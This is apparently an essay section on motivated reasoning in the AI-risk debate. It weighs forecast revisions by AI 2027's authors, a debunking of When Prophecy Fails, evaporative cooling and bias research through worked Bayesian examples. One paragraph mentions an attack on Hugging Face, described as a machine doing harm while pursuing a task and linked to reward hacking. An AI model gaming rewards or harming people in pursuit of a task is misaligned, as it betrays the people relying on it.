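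One reply, from an online discussion of an earlier version of this charge, uses the example of a dog in a burning house. Some observers say the fire will go out. Others say it will grow but somehow won't hurt the dog. A pessimist who says the fire will grow and kill the dog disagrees with the first group about the next few minutes, but he and the second group expect the same things until the very end. Similarly, people worried about AI made testable predictions against anyone who thought machines would never become so capable, but few testable predictions separate them from someone who expects equally capable machines and a good outcome.

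Another participant objected that some theories are vague no matter which theory they compete with. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not green" are both testable, but "the sky may or may not be green" isn't.

Both points are partly right. If two theories give the same probability to everything up to 2030, the likelihood ratio for every event until then is 1, so these events favor neither theory and the disagreement depends on what people believed at the start. But a vague theory that nobody can refute outright can still become much less believable if a bolder one makes correct predictions. Suppose the vague theory gives each of four independent events a 50 percent chance, and the bolder one gives each a 90 percent chance. If all four happen, the odds on the bolder theory rise by a factor of 1.8 each time, or about 10.5 in total.

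By this standard, the friendliness of language models should count against Yudkowsky and Soares if others predicted it and they didn't. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to judge. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, calls it a small example of what the pessimists had described, a machine doing harm without malice because it was pursuing a task. But Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score, among the most plausible risks. An event like the attack had some probability under both theories, and neither side had published a figure.

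A broader version of the charge is that people keep attaching the same fear to new threats. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilization, starting with industrial war after 1918 and continuing through nuclear weapons, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. It concludes that the demand for such apocalypses is much greater than the supply.

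That is some reason to suspect that people find these stories attractive. But different people told them, so the list doesn't show anyone moving from one threat to another to keep the same conclusion. Some of the warnings also led to action, including a treaty limiting warships, so a warning wasn't necessarily a false alarm just because the disaster never came. The lack of extinctions in the record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record one. Palladium also says that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

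### Dread and moral pressure

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that his fear of AI doesn't depend on machines being conscious. He is afraid because something complicated is happening inside them that people can't fully explain or predict.

Fear reveals less about the concerned than about the skeptical. A person who weighed the arguments and concluded that AI might kill her children would be frightened, and so would a person who came to the same conclusion because her friends had. Her response to good news is more useful. If what troubles her is the danger, a strong argument that the danger is small should bring some relief, or at least make her hope that it's right. If it annoys her, she may have something else to protect. (She may also have heard a lot of bad reassurance.)

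Eryk Salvaggio's account of a conference on AI risk suggests that moral pressure can keep people from voicing doubts. Kumar and colleagues describe similar pressure among critics of AI, who treat opposition as a sign of moral seriousness and may pile on anyone who dissents. A shortage of time adds to the pressure, since rechecking an argument can look irresponsible if the machines are a year away. But urgency doesn't always stop people from expressing doubt. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in November 2026, the blogger thezvi called for more time to prepare for superintelligence. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and said that a plan should still work if nothing decisive happens in 2027.

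### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI soon surpasses humans and, in one of two endings, kills them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's timeline roughly matched the median forecast that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when the group began writing. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published many of their estimates over the years, so people can see whether they revise them.

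| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median date for AGI | Lifland's median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When newspapers noticed the later dates, some reported that an expert had postponed the end of the world. AI Futures Project objected that these reports compared the year the authors had once thought most likely with a newer median. The two can differ a great deal, because 2027 can be the most likely single year even if AGI will probably arrive after it. But the authors' medians had also moved later.

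*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their dates slightly earlier again that August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and graded the predictions in *AI 2027*. They judged that AI had been advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. They said their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in a public opinion survey, and that China hadn't yet reorganized its AI industry as they had predicted. They also acknowledged that they might have chosen the numbers in their model to suit what they already believed, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

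They moved in both directions, gave reasons, and named their mistakes without waiting for a critic to find them, which is good evidence against the charge that they never update. A person could still update too slowly, and thezvi complained that many of the revisions to earlier dates that autumn looked like changes people should have made months before.

The revisions concern *when* AGI will arrive, though, and a person can revise a forecast for years without asking whether AGI would be dangerous. They also come from people who chose to publish a record of their forecasts. Others who are concerned about AI have made vaguer forecasts, or none that anyone could check.

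Someone can keep pushing back her date for AGI without being stubborn, though this can resemble Tetlock's "right but early" defense. If she gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in any given year, her median is about three years away, and if AGI doesn't arrive, her median will still be about three years away next year. But each year without AGI should lower her confidence in the 20 percent figure. If she began by thinking the yearly chance was equally likely to be 20 percent or 2 percent, five years without AGI should lower her probability that it is 20 percent to about 27 percent. If she has been saying "three years" just as confidently since 2015, she has failed to update.

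### The flood of 1954

People often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, to suggest that failed forecasts strengthen belief. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had announced that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group undercover. According to the book, after no saucers came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off, and her followers, who had previously avoided publicity, began trying to convert people. Festinger thought they were relieving cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, by winning others over.

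Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central story is false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months through letters, magazine articles and talks with local teenagers. When a cemetery salesman visited in early December and heard about the flood for over an hour, the book counted this as part of a quiet period, but it counted a similar conversation with an air force sergeant two weeks later as a burst of recruiting. Kelly writes that Martin recanted afterwards and that the group soon broke up.

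Riecken also influenced the events he was studying. Martin's followers treated him as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He told one of her chief followers that he was losing his faith, and the man answered passionately that he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message saying that the world had been saved.

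Kelly adds that later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions weakened conviction or recruiting. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that not everyone agrees his work overturns the older research. The evidence for cognitive dissonance also isn't limited to this one case. But if Kelly is mostly right, an observer shouldn't expect worried people to become more certain after a forecast fails. Someone who did would be unusual, so that increased certainty would be better evidence of a motive than Festinger's account implied.

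In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of Kelly's paper, one reader pointed out that Festinger's team had made a bold prediction, seen it fail, and then tried to convert the world to their theory. In Kelly's account, then, the psychologists behaved as they had wrongly said the cult did. Another reader thought the comparison failed because a few authors protecting their careers are too different from a crowd of believers.

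The same discussion mentions Yudkowsky's idea of the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs, which relied on the book. In evaporative cooling, the doubters leave after a failure, so the remaining group is more extreme. This can happen even if everyone updates properly. Suppose five members of a group put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and five put it at 60 percent, for an average of 40 percent. After a disappointing year for AI, all ten cut their estimates by a quarter. The first five, now at 15 percent, lose interest and leave. The other five are at 45 percent, so the group's average has risen, and an observer has to follow individuals to see that every member became less worried.

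### The case for treating both sides alike

Motivated reasoning can affect people who worry about a danger as well as people who dismiss it. In the 2023 project, neither the concerned group nor the skeptics changed their views much in two months. People on both sides also have careers and friendships to protect.

People are also poor judges of their own bias. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people rated themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. They also told people who had rated themselves better than others that such ratings are usually inflated, and most still insisted that their own were accurate or too modest. Ten years later, Richard West and colleagues found that the blind spot was no smaller in more intelligent people. Many of the people most worried about AI come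 from the rationalist movement, which Yudkowsky founded and which tries to help people overcome bias, but knowing the names of biases may mostly help them notice other people's.

Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis of 51 experiments on political bias is the best evidence that opposing sides can be equally biased. The average correlation between people's politics and how they judged information was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a negligible difference.

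Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in 2019 that this is a false equivalence. Most of the experiments gave no way to tell how people ought to have judged the information, so equal averages may hide a difference in how well the evidence supports each side. Suppose two groups each rate their own side's studies 10 points higher than the other side's. If the first group's studies really are 10 points better, its members are judging accurately and only the second group is biased. Experimenters try to prevent this by giving both sides equally good material, but the material people read outside the laboratory may not be equally good. Baron and Jost also thought other research showed differences between liberals and conservatives.

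In the debate over AI risk, the meta-analysis gives no reason to assume that only skeptics are biased, and Baron and Jost's objection is a reason not to assume that both sides are equally biased. All 51 experiments were about politics, so they don't show how biased concerned people are compared with skeptics.

### Why equal rules can give unequal results

Comfort is an obvious motive for dismissing AI risk, but it can't explain why someone would believe in it. A man who expects his children to die before they grow up hasn't chosen that belief to feel better. If his belief is motivated, the motive must be something else, such as belonging or meaning, and these depend on where he lives and works. A researcher in Berkeley may gain friends by worrying about AI, while a nurse in a small town may lose friends by telling her colleagues she is worried. The nurse's concern is therefore less likely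 to be motivated by belonging, though it may be flawed in other ways.

People who are concerned have also usually read the arguments, but this is partly because people who are persuaded are more likely to keep reading. Suppose 1,000 people each read an introductory article about AI risk. It persuades 100 of them, and 60 of those go on to study the subject for years. Of the 900 it doesn't persuade, 20 do. Three-quarters of the people who know the arguments well will then be concerned about the risk, even though the article persuaded only one reader in ten. So a concerned person's knowledge suggests that she isn't avoiding arguments for the risk, which was never in doubt, but it shows little about how she treats arguments against it. The agreement of 60 such people is also weaker evidence for the risk than it appears.

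People can have a financial interest in either belief. Singal thinks it silly to treat Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as unbiased when he urges calm, since few people would lose more from a panic. Big Technology rejects the popular claim that warnings are marketing, made on the grounds that a product that might kill everyone must be very powerful. It argues that the warnings of September 2026 would have been a massive failure as marketing, because they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

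That reply is strong against the simplest version of the claim. Companies don't usually advertise by asking customers to fear the product and governments to restrict it. OpenAI also gave up revenue when it decided not to release a new model. But a large company can want regulation for selfish reasons. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would hardly affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would close most startups. A company's support for a rule would be better evidence of sincere concern if the rule cost that company more than it cost its rivals.

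People who make this claim also tend to confuse companies with their employees. A researcher who resigns and publicly calls his former employer reckless isn't advertising for it. He may be promoting himself, but that is a different accusation and needs its own evidence.

### One threshold, separate estimates

An observer can treat both sides fairly by asking whether each person would keep their belief if the reasons they give for it failed. The observer should also require the same probability, say 80 percent, before calling anyone's belief motivated. But they should estimate the base rate of motivated belief and the likelihood ratios of the signs separately for each side, because the same conduct can be stronger evidence of motivated belief on one side than on the other.

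The figures in this table are invented. They show how often motivated and considered people on each side might display two of the signs.

| Sign | Skeptical: motivated | Skeptical: considered | Ratio | Concerned: motivated | Concerned: considered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a short text from the other side | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Is visibly frightened | 30% | 10% | 3 | 70% | 70% | 1 |

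If 30 percent of the people on each side have motivated beliefs, refusing the text raises the probability that a person's belief is motivated to 39 percent for a skeptic and 63 percent for a concerned person. Fear raises it to 56 percent for a skeptic and leaves it at 30 percent for a concerned person. If only 15 percent of concerned people have motivated beliefs, the probability for one who refuses the text is 41 percent, about the same as the skeptic's 39 percent. None of these figures reaches 80 percent, so the observer shouldn't call anyone's belief motivated from one sign.

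Other people can check whether he follows the rule. Before he looks at a case, he should write down his estimates and give a reason for each difference between the sides. Each reason should be one that someone who disagrees with him about AI could accept. "Believers are frightened because of what they believe" meets that test, while "skeptics are wrong, so they must be avoiding something" doesn't. A colleague can then take transcripts of arguments about AI, black out every word that reveals the speaker's side, and ask him to mark where someone dodges a question or refuses to concede a point. If he marks a passage as a dodge only after he learns which side the speaker is on, he is using two standards.
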